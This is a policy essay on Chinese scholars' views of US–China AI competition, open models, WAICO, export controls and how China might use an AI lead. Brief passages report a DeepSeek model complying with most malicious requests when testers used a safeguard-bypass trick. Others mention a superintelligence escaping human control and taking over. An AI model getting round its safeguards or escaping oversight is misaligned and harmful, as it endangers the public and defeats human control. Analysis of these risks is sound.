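Zheng Yongnian expects America's general decline to be slow, but in a July 2026 article summarised by Sinification, he wrote that its hegemony in AI was growing stronger. He argued that Washington protects industries where America is weak and promotes globalisation in those where it is strong, so that other countries come to depend on it. He also distrusted American claims that China was only days behind in AI, which he thought flattered the Chinese and helped to mobilise resources in the United States.

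His view matters for China's place in the world because he expects AI to become the base of the international order, as earlier industrial technologies were. If he is right, the United States could lose influence in trade and at the UN but regain it by supplying the technology that other economies run on. Da Wei similarly argues that technology is America's last open frontier.

According to Sinification, Huang Ping, a colleague of Zheng's in Shenzhen, wrote that Chinese AI had won the battle of "good enough and cheap" but not that of "the strongest". He thought it had spread so widely partly because the United States had chosen not to stop it. Washington could impose stricter rules on American companies that use Chinese models and press its allies to do the same, as it did with the telecoms company Huawei.

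Huang recommended making open Chinese models so widely used, especially in the Global South, that a blockade would be hard to enforce. Once a Brazilian university has copied a model's weights, no government can recall them, but Washington can still tell American banks not to use the model. China could therefore lose its richest customers even if it kept many of its users.

In a 2025 essay introduced by Sinification's *China's AI Path and the Needham Question*, Huang argued that resilience might matter more than the ability to make breakthroughs, but acknowledged that China's basic research was weak. Cheng Li of the University of Hong Kong is more hopeful about China's chances over time. HKU School of Governance and Policy's *US AI Dominance Vulnerable To China* (2026) reports his view that China's energy supply and large-scale use of AI could gradually narrow the American lead. Li and Zheng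 may both be right, since Zheng was describing the present and Li a process that could take years.

Di and Zhu Songchun, who heads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, both expect the American AI boom to end in a crash. Di thought it would come by 2030 and advised investors to move into gold, silver and Chinese currency. Less reassuringly for China, Zhu argued that the story of a race to build human-level AI has drawn capital from around the world to the United States, where the infrastructure it paid for will stay after the bubble bursts. Di compared the expected crash to the dot-com crash of the early 2000s, which supports Zhu's argument. Many companies failed, but the fibre-optic cables remained, and Amazon and Google went on to dominate their markets.

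### Dependence on American ideas

Zhu thinks China's deeper problem is intellectual. China is among the world leaders in research papers published, but he finds it far too weak at defining problems and opening up new approaches. He wants China to stop following the American idea of the AI race and to pursue general AI through Chinese philosophy, guided more by values than by data.

Zheng had made a related complaint in September 2025, in an interview that Sinification republished as *Sinicising AI*. He said the Chinese model DeepSeek produced knowledge the same way as ChatGPT. Chinese scientists publish their best work in English, and Chinese social scientists rely on Western theories, so a model trained on their work will reproduce Western ideas. On this view, Di's campaign could spread Western thinking through the developing world at China's expense.

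Zheng's remedy is to improve Chinese social science, which he expects to take many years. The state can influence what AI models tell users more quickly, for example by requiring Chinese companies to make their models follow the official line on Taiwan. Such controls can suppress answers, but they do not produce the original theories that Zheng wants.

It is also unclear whether foreigners would prefer a model built on Chinese concepts. The Indonesian developers whom Colville heard about cared about price. Zhu's institute would presumably benefit if China paid for a different route to general AI, so outsiders should judge his proposal by how well the resulting systems work.

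### Does AI concentrate power or spread it?

In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed Claude Mythos, a model that could find and exploit weaknesses in software on its own. The company said it would not release the model broadly because people might misuse it, and gave access only to selected users, including the American and British governments, Amazon, Apple and Google. Li Yan (2026), of the state think tank CICIR, called this an "exclusive AI club" in *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives*.

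Li argues that such models can penetrate finance, energy, telecommunications and defence systems, giving the countries that have them a near-monopoly on digital power. He blames the United States for letting a few companies, and sometimes individuals, decide how to develop the technology and who may use it. He thinks China should respond by becoming technologically independent and offering the world a better way to govern AI.

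Li has a point about exclusion. A bank in Kenya cannot use Mythos to find the holes in its own software, whatever Anthropic's motives are. But Li treats the company's worry about misuse as cover for keeping its lead, when it could have both motives. If Anthropic had published the weights, criminals would have had the model as soon as the bank did. Li's complaint that a few companies hold too much power does not show that the Chinese state would share such a model more widely.

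Cai Cuihong thinks AI spreads power more than it concentrates it. In an April interview, Terry Wu's *AI and New Geopolitics* (2026), she contrasted AI with nuclear weapons, which hold great power in small numbers. AI depends on chips, energy, data and software that many countries and companies supply. For example, America's Nvidia designs the leading AI chips but relies mainly on Taiwan's TSMC to make them, and China processes minerals the industry needs.

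She had set out the theory in *Beyond the Thucydides Trap* (Cai, 2025). The title refers to the idea that a rising power and an established one tend to go to war. Cai accepts that AI sharpens their rivalry by strengthening armies and economies, but she names three things that restrain both powers: shared supply chains, shared dangers, and researchers who work together across borders. She calls the result "symbiotic competition".

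Shared dangers have led to some cooperation. In August 2026 Cai proposed that the two governments warn each other about serious AI accidents, and in September, according to AsiaOne, they set up a channel for communicating about incidents. They have also agreed to keep decisions about nuclear weapons under human control.

Supply chains are a less reliable restraint, because both governments are trying to depend on each other less. China is developing its own chips, and the United States is looking for minerals elsewhere. TSMC also makes its most advanced chips mainly in Taiwan, which the two are most likely to fight over. Cai expects American pressure to raise China's costs at first and to encourage domestic substitutes later. If those substitutes succeed, some of the interdependence her theory describes will disappear.

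### The possibility of a decisive lead

Few of the foreign-policy scholars in this debate write directly about superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) or about an AI lead so large that rivals could not offset it. Di comes closest, describing an American hope that a model will master every field, improve itself faster and faster, and deliver a "dimension reduction strike", a phrase from a Chinese science-fiction trilogy for crushing a less advanced civilisation with superior technology.

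Di doubts this will happen. He suggests that AI may keep getting closer to the goal without ever reaching it, and that American companies facing Chinese competition take comfort in the dream. Cai rejects the idea of a single race "settled once and for all". She expects model capabilities to spread quickly, but thinks chips, computing power and military uses of AI will remain scarce. Neither Di, Cai nor Li says what China should do if it gained a decisive lead itself.

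Whether China can safely follow close behind the leader depends on how fast AI improves. Suppose a single number could measure a model's capability, and China always stays six months behind. If the number doubles every year, the leader's models are about 1.4 times as capable as China's. If AI speeds up research so much that the number doubles every two months, they are eight times as capable. China's cheap models might still sell well, but they would be a poor defence against what the leader could do with better ones.

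Di's argument therefore depends partly on AI progress slowing down, and some of his evidence looks weaker now than when he wrote. He mentioned companies that found writing code with AI less efficient than writing it by hand. Seven months later, Anthropic disclosed Mythos. Its abilities make it harder to dismiss the American approach as a search for immortality, though they do not prove that a model will one day improve itself without limit.

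In a June 2026 collection from Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, Lu Chuanying compares Chinese and American paths to artificial general intelligence (AI able to do most intellectual work). The collection draws on a dialogue the centre has held with the Brookings Institution since 2019.

Chinese leaders have also started to talk about losing control of AI. In DigiChina's forum on the 2026 World AI Conference, Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS said that Xi's July speech contained his first known reference to this risk in AI specifically. She was unsure whether he meant the same thing as Western safety researchers. An essay published the day before in the Party's main theory journal seemed to define human control more broadly than Western debates, which concentrate on superintelligence. Its definition seemed to include preserving people's own judgement.

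The scholars' relative silence may have ordinary causes. Most of them study diplomacy, and the government's "AI Plus" programme, which promotes the use of AI throughout the economy, gives them more reason to write about applications. Military uses of AI are also a sensitive subject. The scholars' silence is therefore weak evidence of what Chinese officials or AI companies expect.

### What China offers to share

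On 17 July 2026 Xi announced the founding of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. Representatives of 29 countries, including China, had signed its founding agreement the day before. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) lists Russia, Indonesia, Brazil, Pakistan and Ethiopia among the members and describes the body as outside the UN system. UN Secretary-General António Guterres still attended the signing, and Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes him calling the organization a "natural development" of an AI governance initiative that Xi proposed in 2023.

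In the speech, Xi said that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country" and encouraged open source. He promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, AI cooperation centres with six regional and international groups, and a Chinese weather-warning system for 30 countries. These offers are useful but modest. If the training places were split evenly among about 130 developing countries, each would get about eight a year. Xi did not promise chips, computing power or lasting access to the strongest Chinese models.

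Open weights could be much more useful to these countries. Zhang Shuyan and Chen Zhimin of Fudan (2026) find that many governments in the Global South, such as those of Brazil and Indonesia, want "sovereign AI" that they can direct themselves. They describe China's approach as combining open models with local deployment. A ministry that runs a model on its own servers can keep using it after a quarrel with Beijing, though it may still need China for updates.

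In the DigiChina forum, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China describes WAICO as a way of drawing developing countries towards Chinese AI. She thinks its offer is more attractive than those of China's earlier technology bodies, but wants to see more countries join before she calls it a success. She also says Chinese companies face pressure to stop releasing their models' weights, because rising training costs mean they need more revenue and because more powerful models are more dangerous if misused.

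### What the draft export controls would hold back

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence, core government work or key information infrastructure. It would also restrict exports of some chip designs. An industry researcher told the newspaper that "core" large models fall into the prohibited category and "important" ones into the restricted category.

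What the draft means for a foreign user depends on how the user gets the model.

| Way of using a Chinese model | Treatment in the draft | Could China withdraw it later? |
|---|---|---|
| Through a website, app or other online service | Outside the controls | Yes, by closing the service |
| By downloading weights already made public | Outside the controls | No, because copies remain |
| By downloading a new open model that contains controlled technology | Simplified licensing before release | Not after release |
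| By installing a restricted model on servers abroad | Needs a licence | Hard to enforce once the user has a copy |

The exemption for open releases covers only technology that is already public. A new model is not public until its developer releases it, so officials can have a say before then. Exporters had to begin registering certain transfers on the day the draft appeared, although the public could comment until 15 November. Within a week, the Chinese developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them abroad, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026). Their approval suggests that Beijing did not intend to end open releases.

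Huang Ping argued in July against restricting foreigners' access to China's strongest models. In August, Cai proposed "tiered openness", with different rules for different technologies, which is closer to what the ministry drafted. Her proposal probably did not prompt the draft, since Reuters had reported in July that officials were already discussing limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI.

Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, defended the draft in Global Times as normal practice among technologically advanced countries and a way to stop others from "cherry-picking" Chinese advances. The ministry also said it wanted to prevent misuse, including by systems that can write malicious software on their own. Anthropic had given a similar reason for keeping Mythos from the public.

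## What does the debate suggest about how the Party would use an AI lead?

Chinese foreign-policy scholars have said so little about how their country should use an AI lead that a reader has to infer their answer from what they say about power in general. Americans who fear such a lead have also often been vague about how China would use it. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, the analyst Paul Triolo complained in 2025 that Washington had built its policy around the "unspecified advantages" China might gain by reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) first.

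### Five ways to use a lead

A government with a clear lead in the most capable AI systems could use that lead in at least five ways, and could combine several of them.

| Option | Reasoning that supports it | Has a scholar made the connection? |
|---|---|---|
| Protect the regime | Wang Honggang's view that China's first task is at home | No, inference |
| Share systems to win followers | Di Dongsheng and Huang Ping on spreading Chinese models; Yan Xuetong on earning trust | Di and Huang yes, for a China that is behind; Yan no, inference |
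| Press regional claims | Yan on putting the neighbourhood first; Zhang Weiwei on acting while Washington is preoccupied | No, inference |
| Bargain with Washington over joint rules | Wang Jisi on offering help in return for better relations; Cai Cuihong on shared dangers | Wang no, inference; Cai yes, without assuming a lead |
| Seek global control | Jiang Shigong on a world empire that rules through technology, money and trade | No, inference |

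The Party could start using an AI lead to protect the regime at once, because this needs no foreign government's consent. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, argues that authoritarian rule has always been limited by its need for people to watch and arrest citizens. A police force reading a million people's messages has to hire thousands of officers, and some of them may sympathise with what they read. A model could do most of the reading. Anthropic points to Xinjiang, where the security agencies already combine facial recognition, biometric records and monitoring of communications.

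The Party's wish to stay in power also gives it a reason to hold AI back. *China won't win the AI race*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a Party so concerned with keeping control would see a very capable AI as a rival, and might stop a dangerous project sooner than Washington would. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* offers limited support for this, reporting that one unnamed Chinese expert at a dialogue in Tokyo said the government was very worried about AI's social and political effects. The forum post also raises a good objection to its own argument, that officials in authoritarian systems tend to hide faults from their superiors, as they did at Chernobyl. The Party could use AI to watch its citizens and still hold back systems it feared it could not control.

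If China led in AI, it would be more likely to offer foreigners an online service than model weights to download. Di and Huang want China to spread its models cheaply, but they were advising a country that is behind. A company in second place gains users by publishing its model's weights and gives away little that the leader lacks. If it moved into first place, the same release would give its best work to every rival. Anthropic says that Chinese companies are starting to keep their strongest models to themselves.

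An AI lead would give China better means of pressing its claims to Taiwan and the South China Sea. But Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* warns that China might also look for leverage in the Taiwan Strait if American technology controls held it back. If so, a lead would remove one motive for a crisis while making China more confident of winning it, so the danger to Taiwan would not simply rise as Chinese AI improved.

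Anthropic expects talks with Beijing on AI safety to go best when the United States is far ahead, because the stronger side has more influence over the terms. A Chinese negotiator could make the same argument for a Chinese lead. Wang Jisi reasoned similarly in 2012 about Washington's need for help in Afghanistan. A leading China could offer to slow down or share safety research in return for an end to the chip controls.

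Global control has the least support in the debate. Jiang comes closest to supporting it with his idea of a world empire, but he has not proposed that China run one with AI. Even the order that Nadège Rolland inferred from Chinese writing covers only part of the world.

The Party's choice would also depend on what it expected AI to do. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) sorts expert opinion into a "dominance" doctrine, in which whoever builds superintelligence first controls everyone else; an "extinction" doctrine, in which nobody can control superintelligence; and a "replacement" doctrine, in which AI mainly takes over human work. A Politburo that held the replacement view would use a lead for growth and exports. If it came to accept the dominance doctrine, it would have a reason to seek global control, one that no scholar in this debate has offered. If it feared extinction,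 it would have a reason to bargain.

All five options assume that the Party could control the AI it had built. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think any analysis that leaves out the problem of control is badly incomplete. They write that a state with a decisive lead could place itself above all others, but that a superintelligence that escaped control "might itself become the hierarch".

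### Would power become cheap?

Scholars who recommend restraint argue that global leadership would be too expensive, provoke a backlash, come too soon or be wrong in principle. An AI lead would affect each argument differently. It would most easily weaken the arguments that leadership is too expensive or that China is too weak, because these depend on China's resources.

There is disagreement about how much easier AI would make it to gain power, and how soon. Anthropic says that a government could field a new military capability "in weeks, not years". Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, disagrees in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He studied how electricity changed armed forces and found that the change took decades and mainly affected communications, transport and logistics. He also doubts that China would quickly adopt what it invented,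 since its businesses use cloud computing at about half the American rate.

Each of them is probably right about different kinds of power. Hacking needs little beyond a model and computers to run it on. Anthropic reports that Firefox's developers, using its Mythos model, fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025, and an attacker could look for such bugs at the same speed. A naval base still needs concrete, sailors and a host government that will tolerate them. An AI lead would therefore cut the cost of spying, censorship and cyberattacks well before it cut the cost of guarding a strait or running clinics in forty countries. It would help the Party coerce others sooner than it would help it supply most of the public goods expected of a leader.

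Ding's historical cases may be a poor guide if AI speeds up its own development, as one reader commented. Rendall and colleagues think this is arguably already in its early stages, since AI systems now do much of the engineering for new ones. Construction would still require physical work, but faster AI research could lead sooner to robots that can do it.

### Could rivals respond?

The argument about backlash is different because, if China's neighbours arm and form alliances whenever it pushes, a stronger China that pushes harder will provoke more of both. The argument stops applying only if they cannot respond effectively.

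Several writers expect that rivals could catch up with a country that leads in AI, though most of them were writing about an American lead. An article from the Lowy Institute argues that the United States probably could not keep superintelligence to itself for long, just as it could not keep the atomic bomb to itself. An article in Lawfare describes AI knowledge as "leaky", because competitors quickly copy it or train their own models on the outputs of the leader's models.

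A Chinese lead might be shorter still. Anthropic cites an analysis that found Huawei would produce only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2 percent in 2027. It also cites reports that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on American chips in South-East Asian data centres. If a Chinese company found a better method, American companies would have far more computing power to apply it with once they had worked it out, and the American government could try to close those data centres to Chinese customers. China would need to fix its chip shortage before it could keep a lead.

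A decisive AI lead would also have to overcome nuclear weapons. Some analysts worry that AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missiles, or run an impenetrable missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures would defeat such efforts even if a superintelligence directed them. Rendall and colleagues, who cite him, are less sure. They suspect that people trying to settle the matter now are like gorillas wondering how humans might beat them.

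The backlash could also come before China gained the lead. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) tell Americans who want to race for superintelligence that if it would give a decisive military advantage, rivals who want to survive have reason to fight before anyone gets it. The same reasoning would apply to a race that China was winning. Rendall and colleagues think a preventive attack on a nuclear-armed state is unlikely, partly because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until late in the race. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and they expect an AI race to make a war over Taiwan more likely.

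China would thus be in the most danger when its lead was large enough to frighten others but not yet large enough to protect it. At that stage, both a cautious Party and an ambitious one would have good reason to keep quiet.

An AI lead need not change arguments against seeking global leadership that rest on principle or on a lack of interest in ruling the world. A government that does not want to police Africa would not start wanting to just because policing became cheaper. But no foreign state could hold China to these arguments, including Jin Canrong's "kingly way."

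### Shi, Da, Wang and Yan

None of these four scholars has said how he would advise China if it led in AI, so the rest of this section applies the reasons they have given for other advice.

An AI lead would weaken part of **Shi Yinhong's** case for restraint. China could take on more commitments if AI made it richer, and would reach the "culminating point" that Shi took from Clausewitz later. His objection that China is active on too many fronts would still hold, because an AI lead would give Japan, India and the United States another reason to work together. But Shi already ranks Taiwan and the arms competition with Washington above the Belt and Road, so he might well advise the Party to put everything into AI and drop its railway projects. China would then have fewer aims, but Taiwan would still be one of them, so this kind of restraint would do little to reassure Taipei.

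**Da Wei** would find it harder to argue that China is too weak to fill America's role if China led in AI. An AI lead would do less to undermine his view that technology could strengthen the United States without restoring its old order. If the United States can gain power without regaining leadership, China can also gain power without becoming the leader. Brazil or Indonesia might buy Chinese AI for its tax office and still join whichever trading bloc suited it. Da also wants China to contribute more to the UN and other bodies. AI could make some contributions cheaper, such as weather warnings or medical advice, so his reasoning implies that a China with an AI lead should do more for others while still declining to take charge.

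**Wang Jisi's** advice is harder to apply, because so much of it depends on where the United States is active. March West has no equivalent in AI, because Washington is not neglecting any important area of it. His idea of cooperating on dangers that neither side wants applies more easily, and suggests bargaining over accidents, criminal hackers and systems that escape control. An AI lead would resolve few of his recent doubts about Chinese leadership. Higher revenue could pay for a better social safety net, but it would not produce soft power or experience of distant countries. A lead would probably also worsen the disagreement over intentions that he already finds so hard to resolve.

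**Yan Xuetong** would change his advice the most, because he wants China's aims to match its strength. His theory gives him no reason to stop at the region once China has won followers there. He thinks protection earns more trust than trade, so he would probably want China to use its AI lead to protect other countries. For instance, China might defend Pakistan's power grid against hackers and later offer Thailand the same protection.

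Under Yan's formula for national strength, a loss of political capability could cancel out the gains from AI. The rising state in the earlier example had a total of (30 + 50 + 20) × 0.9 = 90. If AI doubled its military and economic resources, the total would be (60 + 100 + 20) × 0.9 = 162. But if the leaders also used AI to silence criticism, stopped hearing about their mistakes, and saw their political capability fall to 0.5, the total would return to 180 × 0.5 = 90. The numbers are invented, but the conflict is real in Yan's terms, because automated censorship would protect the regime while removing the criticism that he thinks makes a rising state succeed.

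### How little published restraint proves

This analysis assumes that the scholars mean what they write, and even sincere scholars have limited influence on what the Party decides. It is therefore unclear how much published arguments for restraint by respected Chinese scholars reveal about the Party's aims.

Suppose the Party's aims are either limited or global, and a reader thinks each equally likely. If its aims are limited, the chance that scholars would be publishing such arguments is perhaps 90 percent. If its aims are global, the chance is lower, say 70 percent, because a Party planning to dominate the world might want to prepare its public and might silence people like Shi. The chance would still be fairly high because a patient rival would also have reason to hold back for now.

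In 100 hypothetical cases the Party has limited aims, and in another 100 it has global aims. Scholars would publish articles advocating restraint in 90 of the cases with limited aims and 70 of those with global aims. Limited aims account for 90 of the 160 cases with such articles, so seeing them raises the estimated probability of limited aims from 50 percent to about 56 percent.

The reader's prior view matters far more than the debate does. Someone who began 80 percent sure that China's aims were limited would end at about 84 percent, and someone who began at 20 percent would end at about 24.

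All ten articles are subject to the same censors and funding bodies, so once a reader knows that Beijing tolerates this kind of writing, the tenth article adds very little evidence. If the articles were independent, ten with these odds would raise an estimate from 50 percent to about 93 percent.

Here too, accepting a binding limit would be better evidence. Suppose China were ahead in AI, and the chance of it agreeing to let foreign inspectors into its largest data centres were 30 percent if its aims were limited and 5 percent if they were global. Agreement would then raise the estimated probability of limited aims from 50 percent to about 86 percent. A refusal would lower it only to about 42 percent.

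### Anthropic and Ó hÉigeartaigh

People who work on AI policy in the United States and Britain have been having a separate argument about a Chinese lead. Anthropic published a paper in May 2026 to persuade American policymakers that democracies must stay ahead. It describes two versions of 2028. In the better one, Washington has tightened its chip controls and stopped Chinese companies from training their models on the outputs of American ones. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and democracies set the rules. In the worse one, Washington has not acted and China is close behind. The Party puts AI to use faster than its rivals do, its hackers reach infrastructure in most countries, and Huawei and Alibaba run cheap data centres across the developing world.

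Anthropic fears a close contest partly because companies on both sides would rush to release their models at the expense of safety. It reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese AI companies had published any safety test results as of 2025. In an American government test, one DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for bypassing safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models.

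In the worse of the paper's two scenarios, Chinese models are still a few months behind, so most of the paper is about what the Party could do from a near-tie, though Anthropic's summary also mentions the possibility of China overtaking. The paper's evidence is strongest on repression and hacking, which the Party already practises, and weaker on the step from there to a world run by authoritarian rules. Ding calls that step "a big leap" and recalls that Americans were once just as confident that the internet would spread democracy. He also objects that two scenarios leave out most of what could happen, such as a world in which companies mix American and Chinese components, as the American search company Perplexity does by offering a Chinese model. Anthropic competes with Chinese companies and would gain from the restrictions it recommends. That is a reason to check its figures, but it doesn't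 affect whether its argument about police and enforcers is sound.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, criticized the idea of an AI race in a 2025 essay called *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. He argues that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and that the story of a Chinese dash for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues). He worries that American companies use this story to escape regulation, and that it could come true if China decides it has to respond.

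Ó hÉigeartaigh and the researcher Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was near, that its top leaders had not made AGI a national goal, and that there was no sign of a huge state project to build it. The government wanted AI to raise productivity and move the economy away from cheap exports. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke also saw strong Chinese interest in cooperating on risks, and thought Washington should make use of it.

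Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, by one of his co-authors, updated the case to May 2026. The government's AI Plus plan does not mention AGI, and the new Five-Year Plan mentions it only as something to "explore". Beijing has not gathered the country's computing power in one place, as a state AGI project would require. China's economic planners compare AI to the steam engine and electricity. The article also recounts that in 2017 OpenAI's Sam Altman reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project", a claim one official later concluded was a sales pitch.

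Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum likewise deny, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), that a race to AGI is under way. They also wrote the 2026 paper with Rendall, so the two papers are hardly independent. In that later paper, the three are more guarded, writing that China does not "yet" appear bent on racing. Some evidence points the other way. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* mentions a Chinese announcement of a trillion yuan for AI and robotics, and reports that Beijing had warned leading AI figures against travelling to the United States. Neither shows a race to superintelligence, since a government that saw AI as the new electricity might also spend heavily and restrict its experts' travel.

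Ó hÉigeartaigh writes mostly about whether China is trying to get a decisive lead, and Anthropic about what the Party would do with AI if it had that lead. Both could be right, because a government can gain an advantage it never raced for. A commenter on the LessWrong post suggests that China's industry gives it a fair chance of coming out ahead if the largest gains in power come from automating factories rather than from a single superintelligent model. Anthropic also expects a long contest for advantage rather than a race with a finish line.

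Neither side uses the Chinese debate about leadership. Anthropic cites Chinese military strategists, AI executives, a cybersecurity analyst and state media, but no foreign-policy scholars. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke refer to unnamed policy advisers, but for their views on AGI, not on China's place in the world. The debate contains support and difficulties for each side. Di Dongsheng's advice to push Chinese AI abroad closely resembles Anthropic's worse scenario, but Da Wei's rejection of the American role does not fit it at all. Ó hÉigeartaigh could cite the scholars' near-silence on superintelligence, but he would then have to address Shi and Yan, whose advice to hold back rests largely on China's present strength.
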